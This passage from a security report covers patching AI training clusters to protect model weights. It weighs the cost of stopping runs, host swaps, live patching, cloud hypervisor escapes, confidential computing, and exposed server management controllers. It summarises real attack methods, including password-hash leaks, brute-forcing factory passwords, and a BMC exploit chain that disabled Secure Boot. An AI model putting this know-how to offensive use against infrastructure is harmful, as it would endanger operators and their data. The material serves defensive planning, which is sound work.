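Other papers often cite this run as having a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That figure comes from dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

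| Meta's training runs | GPUs | Unexpected interruptions a day | Per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Recurring job described in 2026 | About 32,000 | About 9 | 2.3 |
| Estimate for the largest clusters | 100,000 | 80 | 6.4 |

The last row comes from Salpekar and colleagues, who expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. The failure rate in their 32,000-GPU job would imply one every 50 minutes at that scale, so a lab should measure its own rate before planning around either number.

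Engineers also stop runs on purpose, and a lab that will stop a run to try faster code has a weak case for refusing to stop it to fix a kernel flaw. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a job on 1,000 GPUs that started 28 times in ten days, partly because engineers kept changing the training method. Over three months, ByteDance recorded 9,582 manual restarts across all its language-model jobs.

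### Meta's maintenance trains

Meta (2024) described updating its GPU fleet with "maintenance trains". A train takes a small group of servers offline, applies all pending updates, returns them to production and moves on to the next group. It covers the whole fleet within a guaranteed time. Meta was updating more than 50 components this way, with many rollouts overlapping.

Meta calls each group a maintenance domain. Larger domains mean fewer interruptions but require more spare capacity. In a fleet of 2,048 hosts, a job that uses every host is interrupted 32 times with domains of 64 hosts and eight times with domains of 256, which require four times as much spare capacity. Meta found that AI jobs lose so much to interruptions that choosing the right size significantly reduced its maintenance overhead.

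Meta's scheduling program, OpsPlanner, puts overlapping operations in a safe order and checks that each host has the required updates before it returns to service. Maintenance trains stop automatically when spare capacity runs out, and Meta drops an upgrade that keeps failing.

The regular trains can take months to reach every server, which is too slow for a flaw with a working exploit. Meta has emergency trains for urgent fixes but gives no figures for their speed.

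### What it costs to patch 2,048 hosts

Suppose a training run uses 2,048 hosts with eight GPUs each, or 16,384 GPUs. A tested fix is ready, an exploit already exists, and updating and checking a group of hosts takes about two hours.

The lab could stop the run, patch every host in parallel and restart. If this takes 2.25 hours, the lab loses 36,864 GPU-hours. Lao and colleagues estimate from Amazon's public prices that a job of this size costs $1.44 million a day, so the stop would cost about $135,000.

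It could also swap in 64 patched spare hosts at a time, then patch the hosts they replace and use those as the next spares. Covering the fleet takes 32 swaps, and if each restart stops the job for 10 minutes, the total loss is about 87,400 GPU-hours. Patching in small groups wastes more than twice as much training time because all 16,384 GPUs wait during each swap.

The swaps add almost no restart time if each one waits for a failure that would have restarted the job anyway. At 7.8 failures a day, 32 swaps take about four days. Holding 64 spare hosts for that long would use about 50,000 GPU-hours if the lab kept them only for this purpose.

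Four days is optimistic, though, because failures come at irregular times. If they are independent, there is a 48% chance that the next one arrives within two hours, before the removed hosts are ready. The lab then has to skip that restart and wait for another. As a result, the rollout takes 6.7 days on average and ties up about 82,000 GPU-hours of spare capacity. Two alternating groups of spares would bring the time back towards four days, but would tie up more GPU-hours per day.

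Many operators already keep spares. Lao and colleagues cite a 6% reserve at Alibaba, which would be about 123 hosts here. A lab could use 64 of these for patching and still have 59 for failures, so the extra cost would be small.

Wan and colleagues describe a similar approach that ByteDance uses to change training code. Its system halts the job at once for urgent fixes and saves less important changes for the next failure. If no failure comes within a set time, such as 24 hours, it applies them anyway. The system updates the job's software without replacing the hosts, so it wouldn't install new firmware, but the same time limit would suit host patches.

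Installing fixes only when hardware fails works badly on smaller jobs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 60 servers, with four spares, that had hardware trouble almost every week. Swapping in four patched servers at each failure would take about 15 weeks to cover the cluster. Stopping all 480 GPUs for 2.25 hours to patch them all at once would lose only 1,080 GPU-hours.

### Replacing hosts without a full restart

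Newer methods do most of the preparation while training continues. In *TrainMover*, the replacement host first runs a practice step in isolation, using recorded data in place of messages from other hosts. This step triggers the slow work of starting the software and reserving GPU memory. Meanwhile, the system prepares the new network connections. When everything is ready, the job pauses, the old host copies its current state to the new one, and the system replaces only the connections between changed hosts.

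On 1,024 GPUs, planned swaps paused training for less than 20 seconds. In smaller tests, replacing up to a third of the GPUs at once took about six seconds, because the pairs of hosts copied their state in parallel. If each pause also lasted 20 seconds on 16,384 GPUs, 32 swaps would lose about 2,900 GPU-hours instead of 87,400. Nobody has published a test at that scale, and the software needs changes to the training framework and the communication library that a lab can't make on the day of an advisory.

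*PHOENIX* (2026) also replaces failed hosts with spares and repairs the connections without restarting the whole job. Training resumed about 40 seconds after each failure the researchers caused.

Meta's method divides the job into replicas, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on different data. When a host fails, only its replica stops. Once repaired, that replica copies the current state from the others. In a test with 98,000 GPUs in 12 replicas, Salpekar and colleagues cut the time the whole job stalled from 10 minutes to three. They calculate that, with a failure every 18 minutes, useful training time would rise from 44% to 80%.

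The same design would let an operator patch one replica at a time without any spare hosts. Taking each of the 12 replicas offline for two hours would lose about 197,000 GPU-hours, plus up to 59,000 from the stalls. Stopping all 98,000 GPUs for 2.25 hours would lose about 221,000, so the rolling update saves no GPU time and leaves some hosts exposed for a day. Its advantage is that a faulty patch would disable one replica instead of the whole run. Meta tested the method on failures, not patching, and found no clear effect on the quality of the finished model. It could only study this effect with small models on 256 GPUs.

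Another approach is to do some of the work twice, so that training can continue when a host is lost. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs. The duplicated work raised computation two to three times, which might make sense where failures take up much of the schedule but would be a lot of extra computation just to install patches.

### Live patching the kernel

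To make a live patch, the distributor packages new versions of the faulty functions in a kernel module. Once an administrator loads the module, the running kernel redirects calls from the old functions to the new ones, so the host doesn't need a reboot.

The kernel can't always switch every task to the patched code at once, because a task may be halfway through an old function. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* page, the kernel therefore switches tasks one by one, when it is safe to do so. This usually takes a few seconds, but a task that stays inside an old function can delay the transition indefinitely. Until the transition finishes, the host is only partly patched and no other live patch can begin its own.

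An administrator can force a live patch's transition to finish, but the Linux kernel documentation warns that this may damage the system and advises getting clearance from the patch's distributor first. After forcing a patch, the administrator should plan a reboot and apply no more live patches. A fleet inventory should record whether each transition finished as well as whether the host loaded the module.

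Live patching helps with flaws such as Copy Fail. After the flaw was disclosed on 29 April 2026, Ubuntu released a mitigation that disabled the affected kernel module, corrected kernels, and a live patch whose version number varied by kernel type and release. A lab with a supported kernel could use the live patch to fix the flaw on its training hosts without stopping the run.

Live patching can change only kernel code, and only functions that the kernel's tracing system can intercept. Fixes that alter how several functions share data are harder to apply safely. According to the documentation, live patching is not fully supported on processor architectures without reliable stack traces, so operators of Arm-based servers should first check whether their kernel provides them.

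Kernel live patching can't change the firmware of a GPU, network card or BMC. It might work on a GPU driver, because it can replace functions in kernel modules, as Meta does with its network card's driver. But someone has to build and test each live patch, and NVIDIA normally delivers driver fixes as new versions. The container toolkit runs outside the kernel, so it needs its own update.

The table compares the choices for the 2,048 hosts, assuming that the first group of spares already has the patch and including the full cost of the spares in the cost of the rollout.

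| Choice | Training lost (GPU-hours) | Idle spares (GPU-hours) | Time until the last host is fixed | Exposed host-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything at once | 36,900 | Few | 2.25 hours | Under 200 |
| 32 planned swaps with 10-minute restarts | 87,400 | 34,500 | 2.8 days | 2,900 |
| 32 swaps at failures | Almost none | 82,200 | 6.7 days | 7,000 |
| 32 planned swaps with 20-second pauses | 2,900 | 31,800 | 2.6 days | 2,700 |
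| Wait 30 days for the run to end | None | None | 30 days | 61,400 |
| Live-patch the kernel over two hours | Almost none | None | 2 hours, for some kernel flaws only | About 90 |

If the lab has no spares already, stopping everything is much faster than waiting for failures and costs less than half as much.

### Mixed versions within one job

Patching hosts in groups leaves old and new versions running in the same job for a while. Meta allows this for drivers and other low-level components, but keeps the software inside the job's containers, including the CUDA library, identical on every host. It found few outright incompatibilities apart from CUDA versions, but consistency still mattered because engineers can trace a fault more easily when all the hosts are alike.

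Mixed firmware can also cause network problems. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by Meta's engineers, lists firmware inconsistencies among the problems they had to solve to reach more than 100,000 GPUs.

A lab should decide before an emergency which components can run different versions on different hosts in the same job. Mixed BMC versions rarely affect a training job, but mixed driver or network-card versions might. The lab should therefore move all of a job's hosts to the new driver or network-card version together, unless it has tested a job running on both versions. If GPU servers share a high-speed link within a rack and need matching firmware, the operator has to swap the whole linked group.

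### When the numbers change

A new driver can cause small numerical differences, which spread through the whole model even if only one host has the new version. These differences are usually harmless, but a real fault can look the same at first.

When ByteDance's engineers restart a job after a code change, they sometimes go back several steps, repeat them and check that the losses match exactly. A lab can do the same after a patch. Wan and colleagues also describe a test in which every machine runs one training step on a small reference model with the same input, and the system removes any machine whose output differs. During a rollout, the lab should compare patched hosts only with other patched hosts, since the new driver may legitimately change the result.

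Meta goes further and runs repeatable training on single hosts. This requires fixing the order of the data, turning off certain optimisations and forcing the software to use calculations that always give the same answer. Engineers can then compare whole checkpoints. These settings slow training, so they suit a test better than the run itself.

A faulty chip can also corrupt results without raising an error, and this happens often enough that engineers could mistake it for a problem with the patch during a rollout. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, which Salpekar and colleagues traced to seven hosts after investigations that took hours or days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. At that rate, the chance of at least one during a 6.7-day rollout is between 38% and 62%, even if the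 patch has no faults. The lab should therefore test the suspect host before it rolls back a security fix.

### Hosts that fail to restart and limits on power

Rebooting thousands of hosts will probably break a few. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of not coming back, the chance that all 2,048 return is 13%. A job that needs every host would then stay down until a technician repaired the last one, and 2.25 hours of downtime could become a day. Six spares raise the chance of a prompt restart to more than 99%. ByteDance uses the same kind of calculation for ordinary failures, keeping enough spares to cover them 99% of the time.

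Some hosts restart but run slowly, and in synchronous training one slow host delays all the others. The operator therefore needs to test each host's speed and network links before returning it to the job.

Power can limit how quickly the job resumes. At 700 watts each, the GPUs in the example can together draw about 11.5 megawatts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that power use across the data centre can change by tens of megawatts when a job starts or stops, which strains the grid. In Meta's later test with 98,000 GPUs, equipment that smooths such changes added 45 seconds to each stall.

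Suppose the site's power system can handle restarting the hosts only in 16 groups, five minutes apart. The last group starts 75 minutes after the first, which increases the GPU-hours lost to the stop by 20,480, or more than half. The lab should agree on the restart sequence in advance with the people who run the building.

### Deciding whether to stop the run

Some measures don't require a decision about the run. The lab can apply a live patch, if one exists, and the stopgaps it would use if there were no patch. It can also patch the spares and run a test job on them, which has to happen before any wider rollout.

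For whatever remains, the lab can compare the cost of a stop with the expected loss from leaving hosts exposed:

**Stop now if days of exposure avoided × daily chance of theft × cost of theft > extra cost of stopping**

If one unpatched host gives a route to the weights, the days of exposure run until the last host is fixed. Otherwise, they come from the formula for host-days. Under the earlier assumptions of a $1 billion loss and a one-in-100,000 daily chance of theft, each day of exposure has an expected cost of $10,000. Suppose the lab already has spares. Waiting for failures leaves some hosts exposed for 6.7 days, an expected loss of $67,000, which is less than the $135,000 cost of stopping. Stopping is better than waiting 30 days for the run to end, which has an expected loss of $300,000.

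If the daily chance is above about one in 50,000, the lab should stop the run at once instead of waiting for failures. Even without a precise estimate, the lab can judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold. It may be well below if the hosts accept only reviewed code from a small team, but it could easily be above if they also run AI agents, outside packages or other people's jobs, especially once someone has published an exploit.

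The calculation doesn't apply when the lab has signs of an intruder. The lab should then stop the job, save the evidence in memory and resume from a checkpoint that predates the suspected break-in. The fast swapping methods copy the current state from an old host to a new one, so they could copy tampered weights too.

If 12 advisories in a year each required a stop of 2.25 hours, the run would lose 27 hours, or 0.3% of the year. By comparison, Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3% to 5% of its time to failures. A lab that finds a 0.3% loss unacceptable is probably judging each stop by how disruptive it feels that day rather than by the total over a year.

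The head of the training team shouldn't make this decision alone, because a stop delays that team's work while the loss from a theft falls on the whole company. The head of security, or a deputy on call, should have the authority to stop runs without asking anyone, up to a set number of hours each quarter. In the example, seven hours would cover three stops. The training team can choose when to stop, within a deadline such as the next failure or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

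An executive responsible for both the model and its security should decide on longer stops. If that person hasn't decided by the deadline, the stop should go ahead, since otherwise a slow reply has the same effect as a refusal. Anyone who refuses a stop should record the reason, the expected exposure and a date to reconsider. On-call staff need the technical access to carry out the stop and should practise it on a smaller job first.

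## Relying on a cloud provider to patch the hypervisor

A lab that rents its cluster can choose when to interrupt a training run, but the provider decides when a patched hypervisor is ready and which hosts get it first. The lab usually can't see which hypervisor version its hosts are running.

### Three ways to rent GPUs

A lab can rent GPU virtual machines, whole physical servers (bare metal), or a dedicated cluster that a provider builds for that lab alone. The table shows who usually patches each layer.

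| Layer | GPU virtual machine | Bare-metal rental | Dedicated cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC, system and GPU firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider, on dates agreed with the lab |
| Switches and fabric manager | Provider | Provider | Provider, or the lab by contract |
| Hypervisor and its host kernel | Provider | Lab, if it installs one | Whoever the contract names |
| Kernel and GPU driver that jobs use | Lab | Lab | Usually the lab |
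| Scheduler | Lab, or provider of a managed service | Lab | Whoever the contract names |
| What the lab can check itself | Its own software | Its own software, some firmware versions | Whatever access it negotiated |

A bare-metal tenant that runs virtual machines on its servers has to patch the hypervisor itself. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs customers' code in small virtual machines on bare-metal servers from AWS. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that the researcher Paulos Yibelo escaped from one of these machines and took control of the host. Vercel was responsible for the Linux system on that server, even though AWS owned the hardware.

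Virtual machines for large training jobs usually have eight GPUs and fill a whole server, so no other customer shares the host. To exploit a hypervisor flaw on such a server, an attacker must first get into the lab's own virtual machine or the provider's management systems. But the lab's login servers, storage gateways and schedulers often run on small virtual machines that share hosts with other customers' machines, and they hold passwords that give access to the rest of the cluster. The lab should therefore ask the provider about the hypervisors under those machines too.

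### Why a machine with GPUs can't simply move to a patched host

GPU passthrough gives one virtual machine direct control of a physical GPU. A hardware unit restricts the GPU to that machine's memory, and the hypervisor does little after the initial setup. With vGPU, several virtual machines share one GPU. A program on the host, NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, gives each machine its share and handles some of its requests. A malicious virtual machine that corrupts the manager may be able to take over the host. Large training jobs generally use passthrough because they need whole GPUs.

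Providers can often use live migration to patch the host under an ordinary virtual machine without shutting the machine down. The hypervisor copies the machine's memory to a patched host while the machine keeps running, then copies whatever changed in the meantime. It pauses the machine briefly to copy the last changes, then resumes it on the new host.

GPU passthrough usually prevents a provider from moving a running virtual machine to another host, because the hypervisor has no general way to read out a calculation in progress inside one GPU and restore it in another. Network cards that the virtual machine controls directly cause the same difficulty. Copying the data would be quick, since eight H100 GPUs hold 640 GB of memory and a 400-gigabit link could transfer that in about 13 seconds. Some hypervisors can move virtual machines that use vGPUs, if the new host has the same GPU model and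 compatible software.

The tenant therefore gets a maintenance notice. Google Cloud, for example, has traditionally given an hour's warning before stopping virtual machines with GPUs for host maintenance. That is enough time to save a checkpoint, but perhaps not to find a replacement host. Longer notice is more convenient but less safe, because hosts can stay unpatched for longer. If a provider allows 14 days and the lab releases all 2,048 hosts for maintenance on the last day, the delay adds about 28,700 host-days of exposure. Releasing them evenly over the first four days would cut that to about 4,100.

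### An escape through GPU virtualisation

In a bulletin on 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws, including CVE-2026-47574, a critical flaw in the Linux version of the Virtual GPU Manager. HardverFokusz's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.9 out of 10 for this flaw. NVIDIA rated 13 of the other 15 vGPU flaws high, based on a comparison of HardverFokusz's totals with the driver counts in Security NEXT.

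The manager had needed similar fixes before. GCVE (2025) describes a flaw, published in August 2025, that might let a malicious virtual machine run code in the manager. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* covers another memory error, from the May 2026 bulletin. A provider that rents out shared GPUs should expect to update the manager regularly.

HardverFokusz and Security NEXT don't mention any attacks or say when any cloud provider finished installing the September fix. A tenant has to ask its provider whether it runs the Virtual GPU Manager and when it updated the last host. A lab that used only passthrough was probably not exposed to this flaw, despite its near-maximum score.

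CISA judged that exploiting the August 2025 flaw could not be automated but would have total technical impact. If it rates the new flaw the same way, and a host that anyone can rent counts as publicly exposed, its 2026 directive would allow 14 days to patch the flaw.

### Escapes that attackers used before the fix

ESXi is a hypervisor that Broadcom sells under the VMware name. Many companies run it in their own data centres, and some clouds rent it out. On 4 March 2025, Broadcom fixed three ESXi flaws that attackers were already using. An attacker with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could combine the flaws to take over the host, and every tenant has those rights in its own virtual machine. CISA added all three to the KEV catalogue the same day.

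The attacks may have started much earlier. In January 2026 the security company Huntress described a set of ESXi exploits with a folder name dated 19 February 2024, 379 days before the fix. The folder name is weak evidence of when anyone used the exploits, but if the date is right, even systems patched as soon as the fix came out had already been exposed for more than a year.

AWS and Google run their main services on their own hypervisors, so these flaws didn't affect most of their customers. Google also rents out managed ESXi clusters, and told those customers that it had patched their hosts or was doing so. Each customer had dedicated hosts, so an attacker could reach a host only by escaping from one of that customer's own virtual machines. Other operators patched more slowly, and two days after the fix, the Shadowserver Foundation's scans still found about 37,000 vulnerable ESXi servers,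 though these were not necessarily cloud hosts.

### Leaks through the processor

Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. They discard the results of wrong guesses, but traces remain in their caches, and a program can sometimes use those traces to read another program's data.

On 7 May 2025, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues told Google and AWS about L1TF Reloaded, an attack of this type (*Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, 2025). A malicious customer could read data from the host and from other customers' virtual machines with no prior knowledge of them. According to SecurityWeek, the attack used a weakness in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to bring data into the processor's innermost cache, then read it there using L1TF, an Intel flaw from 2018. On Google's cloud, the researchers identified the other virtual machines on the host, listed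 the programs in their target and extracted a web server's private key. On AWS they obtained only non-sensitive host data.

The researchers attacked only their own virtual machines, on hosts they had rented for themselves. They made the attack public at the hacker conference WHY2025 in August, about three months after the report. CyberScoop reported that both providers had patched it. AWS said the attack didn't affect customers' data on its Nitro hypervisor, and the researchers' results support this, though AWS sponsored part of their work. Google paid the researchers $151,515 and, according to SC Media, applied fixes to the affected systems. Before those fixes, other Google customers on the same kind of host were presumably vulnerable.

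The researchers' group, VUSec, has published the attack code, so attackers already have an exploit for any hosts a provider hasn't fixed. Intel removed L1TF from its processors in about 2019, so servers built for recent GPUs are safe from this attack, but a lab's small virtual machines may still run on older servers.

VMScape, from researchers at ETH Zurich, targets QEMU, a program that many Linux hosts use to run virtual machines. The researchers told AMD and Intel about it on 7 June 2025 and published it on 11 September. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* lists all AMD Zen processors, and some older Intel ones, as vulnerable. The AMD processors include the new Zen 5, according to Root's *Virtual-machine escape* (2025). According to Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025), Linux developers extended existing protections to QEMU and similar programs.

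The VMScape attack read data at 32 bytes a second on a Zen 4 processor. Copying a terabyte of weights at that speed would take about a thousand years, but copying a 32-byte encryption key takes a second once the attacker has found it. The attack therefore threatens the weights indirectly, by exposing keys to the storage that holds checkpoints. Google and AWS use their own software instead of QEMU, so VMScape mainly concerned other clouds. Nobody has reported its use against a cloud customer.

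| Flaw | Private report | Public disclosure | Fix on every host | Known harm to cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-47574 in vGPU | Not found | 30 September 2026 | Not found | None reported |
| ESXi flaws | Not found | 4 March 2025 | Not found | Attacks before the fix; victims not named |
| L1TF Reloaded | 7 May 2025 | August 2025 | Google and AWS reported fixes; completion dates not found | None reported |
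| VMScape | 7 June 2025 | 11 September 2025 | Not found | None reported |

The column for fixes on every host contains no dates, and a tenant needs such a date to calculate its exposure.

### What early notice is worth

Large providers often learn of a flaw under embargo and can patch before attackers hear of it. In September 2014 AWS rebooted nearly 10% of its virtual servers to fix a flaw in the Xen hypervisor, and finished the day before the Xen project published the details.

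Suppose two providers have 4,000 hosts each, and both need two days for testing and ten for the rollout. One gets the fix 14 days before disclosure, and the other gets it on the day of disclosure. An exploit appears 12 hours after the details become public. The table applies the earlier exposure formulas, first with an intact embargo and then with a leak seven days before the planned disclosure, where the public fix still arrives on the original date.

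| Provider | Host-days if the embargo holds | Host-days if the details leak |
|---|---|---|
| With 14 days' notice | 0 | 4,050 |
| Without notice | 26,000 | 54,000 |

A leak harms both, but the provider with early notice has already patched more than half of its hosts. It loses that advantage if it waits until the disclosure date to start patching.

Smaller clouds have missed advance notice before. Google, Amazon and Microsoft knew about the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown well before January 2018, while several smaller hosting companies learned of them from the news. That embargo broke six days early, and the Dirty Frag case suggests that AI-assisted searching makes such leaks more likely. Hertogh and colleagues sent their report to Google and AWS, and a smaller cloud with the same processors may have first heard of the attack at the conference. Openwall (2025), a security mailing list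 that many Linux operators follow, did not receive a message about VMScape until two months after its disclosure.

A smaller provider may also depend on a Linux distributor for the fix. The flaw that Yibelo found at Vercel, CVE-2026-99999, was in the Linux network code. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that developers accepted the fix on 8 October 2026 and merged it into the main kernel on 14 October, while some distributions still hadn't shipped it. A provider that builds its own kernel could use the fix without waiting for a distribution, but attackers could also study it immediately.

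KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* describes a later flaw on AMD servers. Debian's stable releases still had no fix for it on 21 November. The flaw affects only hosts that let virtual machines run their own hypervisors. Providers could block it by turning that feature off, so a tenant of a Debian-based cloud could ask whether its provider had done so.

There is less direct evidence on how well small GPU clouds patch. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Yakir Kadkoda of the security company Lava argues that these clouds add GPUs faster than they can secure them. But Lava's evidence is about exposed monitoring tools, many of which customers had installed themselves.

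For shared virtual machines, a large provider with its own hypervisor is probably the safer choice, but its tenants still have to trust that it has patched every host. A lab that can patch the operating system quickly itself can avoid much of this reliance by renting bare metal.

### FedRAMP's rules from December 2026

Government rules may give customers some of the missing evidence. On 16 June 2026 FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for US federal use, issued notice NTC-0014. From 7 December 2026, the notice requires every certified service to follow two sets of rules, one on finding and fixing vulnerabilities and one on evaluating and reporting them. FedRAMP had planned to require both from June 2027, but brought the date forward after CISA issued its directive.

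A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and all federal agencies receive notice of the plan. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. Most providers have used monthly vulnerability scans until now, which FedRAMP considers insufficient.

Under the new rules, a provider must evaluate whether attackers can probably reach and exploit each flaw. It must also fix flaws in the KEV catalogue by CISA's deadlines unless it has a valid technical reason not to. It can make a flaw less urgent with a compensating control instead of a patch. A provider can therefore comply while some hosts still run the old hypervisor, so a customer should ask which flaws it fixed and which it only mitigated.

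The reports are meant for federal agencies, but a private lab can try to get them under a confidentiality agreement. It can also check whether a service is certified and ask whether it is under a corrective action plan. The lab should make sure the certification covers the region and type of machine it rents, because a provider's certification may cover its government cloud but not its newest GPU cluster. Even a full report may describe the service as a whole rather than the lab's own hosts.

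### What to put in the contract

As with a server maker, the lab should negotiate these terms before it signs.

| Term | What to ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated hosts | No other customer on the lab's servers, including its small virtual machines | Doesn't protect against someone already in the lab's machines |
| Advance notice | A warning of urgent security maintenance, with a named contact on each side | An embargo may prevent the provider from giving the reason |
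| Patch-time commitment | A deadline for the last host, by type of flaw | The provider measures its own performance |
| Attested host versions | A signed record of the hypervisor build and firmware on each host | Few providers are likely to offer it |
| Right to force a migration | A patched replacement on request, before the lab gives up the old host | The provider needs spare GPUs |
| Right to leave | Termination without penalty after repeated missed deadlines | The lab needs somewhere to go |

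The patch deadline should again run from the day the provider receives the fix, which the provider can report after any embargo ends. A three-day deadline for a virtual machine escape would be demanding, but the provider could meet it by applying a compensating control to hosts it can't yet restart and telling the lab which hosts those are.

A kernel version number isn't enough evidence that a host has been patched. *CVE-2026-99999*, by the hosting company ITLDC, points out that Linux distributors often add fixes to older kernels without moving to a newer version. The record should give the exact build running and the date the host started it.

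A credit on the bill is a poor remedy for a missed patching deadline. At the public prices used earlier, a month on 16,384 GPUs costs about $43 million, so a 10% credit would be worth $4.3 million. That might persuade a provider to patch faster, but it would cover less than 1% of the assumed $1 billion loss from stolen weights. The rights to move workloads and to leave the provider are more useful because the lab can use them before a theft.

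If the lab forces a migration by stopping a virtual machine and starting it again, the new host may also be unpatched, or another customer may take the GPUs before the restart. The provider should therefore have to supply a patched replacement before the lab stops the machine.

The lab should also practice moving its training to a second cloud provider. Over a 100-gigabit link, a 6 TB checkpoint would take eight minutes to copy and 5 petabytes of training data would take 4.6 days, so the lab should keep a copy of the data at the second provider in advance. It can then test the plan by resuming a small job there from a recent checkpoint. Because someone could also steal the weights from the second provider, the lab should store only encrypted copies there and keep the keys itself.

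### Confidential computing

Confidential computing reduces how much a tenant has to trust the hypervisor. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor can't read. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the H100 onwards can extend the protection to GPU memory.

Before the virtual machine receives any secrets, the processor signs a report containing a hash of the software the virtual machine started with and the versions of the processor's own security firmware. The GPU produces a similar report on its firmware. Neither report shows whether the provider has patched the hypervisor, because the system is designed on the assumption that the hypervisor may be hostile. The reports also can't show that the software inside the virtual machine is free of flaws. A hostile hypervisor can still switch the virtual machine off.

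The lab can use these reports to enforce a patch deadline. It encrypts the weights and runs a key server that releases the key only to virtual machines whose reports show the required firmware versions. After an advisory, the lab raises the minimum version, and virtual machines on hosts that the provider hasn't updated can no longer obtain the key. Virtual machines that already have the key keep it until they restart, so the lab has to restart them too. The job then can't resume on a host until the provider updates it.

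AMD's SEV-SNP protection depends on firmware and microcode (updatable instructions inside the processor) that need patches of their own. On 25 September 2024, Google's researchers told AMD about a flaw that let someone with administrator rights on a host load their own microcode and defeat SEV-SNP. AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December and planned to keep the details secret until February, but release notes for an ASUS system-firmware update mentioned the flaw in January. AMD and Google published it on 3 February 2025, 131 days after the report. Tenants could then check their attestation reports for the corrected microcode, which they couldn't have done for an ordinary hypervisor patch.

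Someone with physical access to a server can forge its attestation reports. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that an attacker can extract the keys that sign Intel's reports by attaching a device to the server's memory modules. No patch prevents this, so the lab still has to ask who can enter the provider's data centre and open its servers.

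## Isolating the management network while firmware stays unpatched

A lab waiting for a BMC firmware patch can still limit who can connect to its BMCs. Administrators normally reach them through an out-of-band management network, which keeps working when a server's operating system crashes. If only a few trusted machines can use that network, a flaw in the BMC's login becomes much harder to exploit.

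The US agencies NSA and CISA published a joint information sheet on protecting BMCs in June 2023. NSA's technical director, Neal Ziring, said in the press release that organisations frequently overlook defences for these controllers (NSA, 2023). CISA (2023) said organisations often miss strong credentials, firmware updates and network segmentation. CISA's *BOD 23-02* (2023), issued the day before the information sheet, required federal civilian agencies to deal with management interfaces they had left open to the internet.

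### How many BMCs are on the internet

The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that on 6 May 2026 the security company Lava found 36,872 machines on the public internet that answered IPMI, an older protocol for managing servers. Of these, 24,650 returned a hash calculated from an account's password to anyone who requested it. An attacker can test guesses against the hash on their own computers, so the BMC records no failed logins. The weakness is part of the IPMI 2.0 standard and has no patch.

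Some server makers now give each machine its own factory password, but these are too short to resist guessing. Supermicro's are ten capital letters. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try all 141 trillion combinations in about an hour. HPE's factory passwords are shorter, and a test server needed 32 seconds for each. Lava also recovered the factory passwords of two BMCs at a US company that rents out GPU servers. The company closed the exposure after Lava reported it. At the rate Lava estimated for Supermicro, trying every possibility for a random password of 16 letters and digits would take about 39 billion years.

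In *Lights Out*, the security researcher HD Moore (2026) reports a broader scan that found 83,659 exposed BMCs, including some that answered only through other services, such as Redfish. He classed another 27,796 addresses as decoys, 22% of everything that answered, so a count that includes them could be far too high. Moore found 24,129 hosts that leaked password hashes, close to Lava's figure. TechSpot gives "as many as 75,000" for his research, but that number is probably wrong, because only 40,634 hosts in the scan answered IPMI at all.

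Neither study shows how many of these BMCs belong to training clusters. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* describes one way they end up online. If a BMC that shares a network port with its host loses its settings, it can request an address on whatever network the cable is plugged into. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that new exposures kept appearing during Lava's study, so the problem isn't limited to old mistakes.

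Moore found that 47% of a sample of 130,448 BMCs inside company networks leaked a password hash, compared with 19% of those on the internet. The internal sample came from customers of his company, runZero, so it may not be typical. Moore also sees survivor bias in the internet figures, presumably because the weakest devices there don't stay online for long.

### What NVIDIA's researchers did from a BMC

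NVIDIA's offensive research team found 18 flaws in AMI's MegaRAC firmware and presented them at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, according to InfoconDB's *Breaking BMC* (2023). The firmware still had the IPMI hash leak, which researchers had first reported in 2013. To use the leak, the team needed a valid user name, which they worked out from small differences in the BMC's response times. They also gained access to the complete user database, where the encrypted passwords were stored beside their keys.

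Another flaw was a memory error that an attacker could trigger before logging in. NVIDIA found it fairly easy to exploit because the firmware lacked standard defences, such as placing code at random locations in memory.

The team used the BMC's remote console to change how the host started, which gave it a command line on the host. It turned off Secure Boot by writing directly to the chip that holds the host's system firmware settings. A password on the settings menu would block changes made through the menu, but probably not a direct write to the chip.

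NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker access to a whole fleet, although every step it describes took place within one server. The company advises operators to isolate BMCs, patch them aggressively, and watch for changes in firmware, settings and logins. It also wants buyers to ask how vendors build and test BMC firmware and insist on the missing memory defences.

### Building the management network

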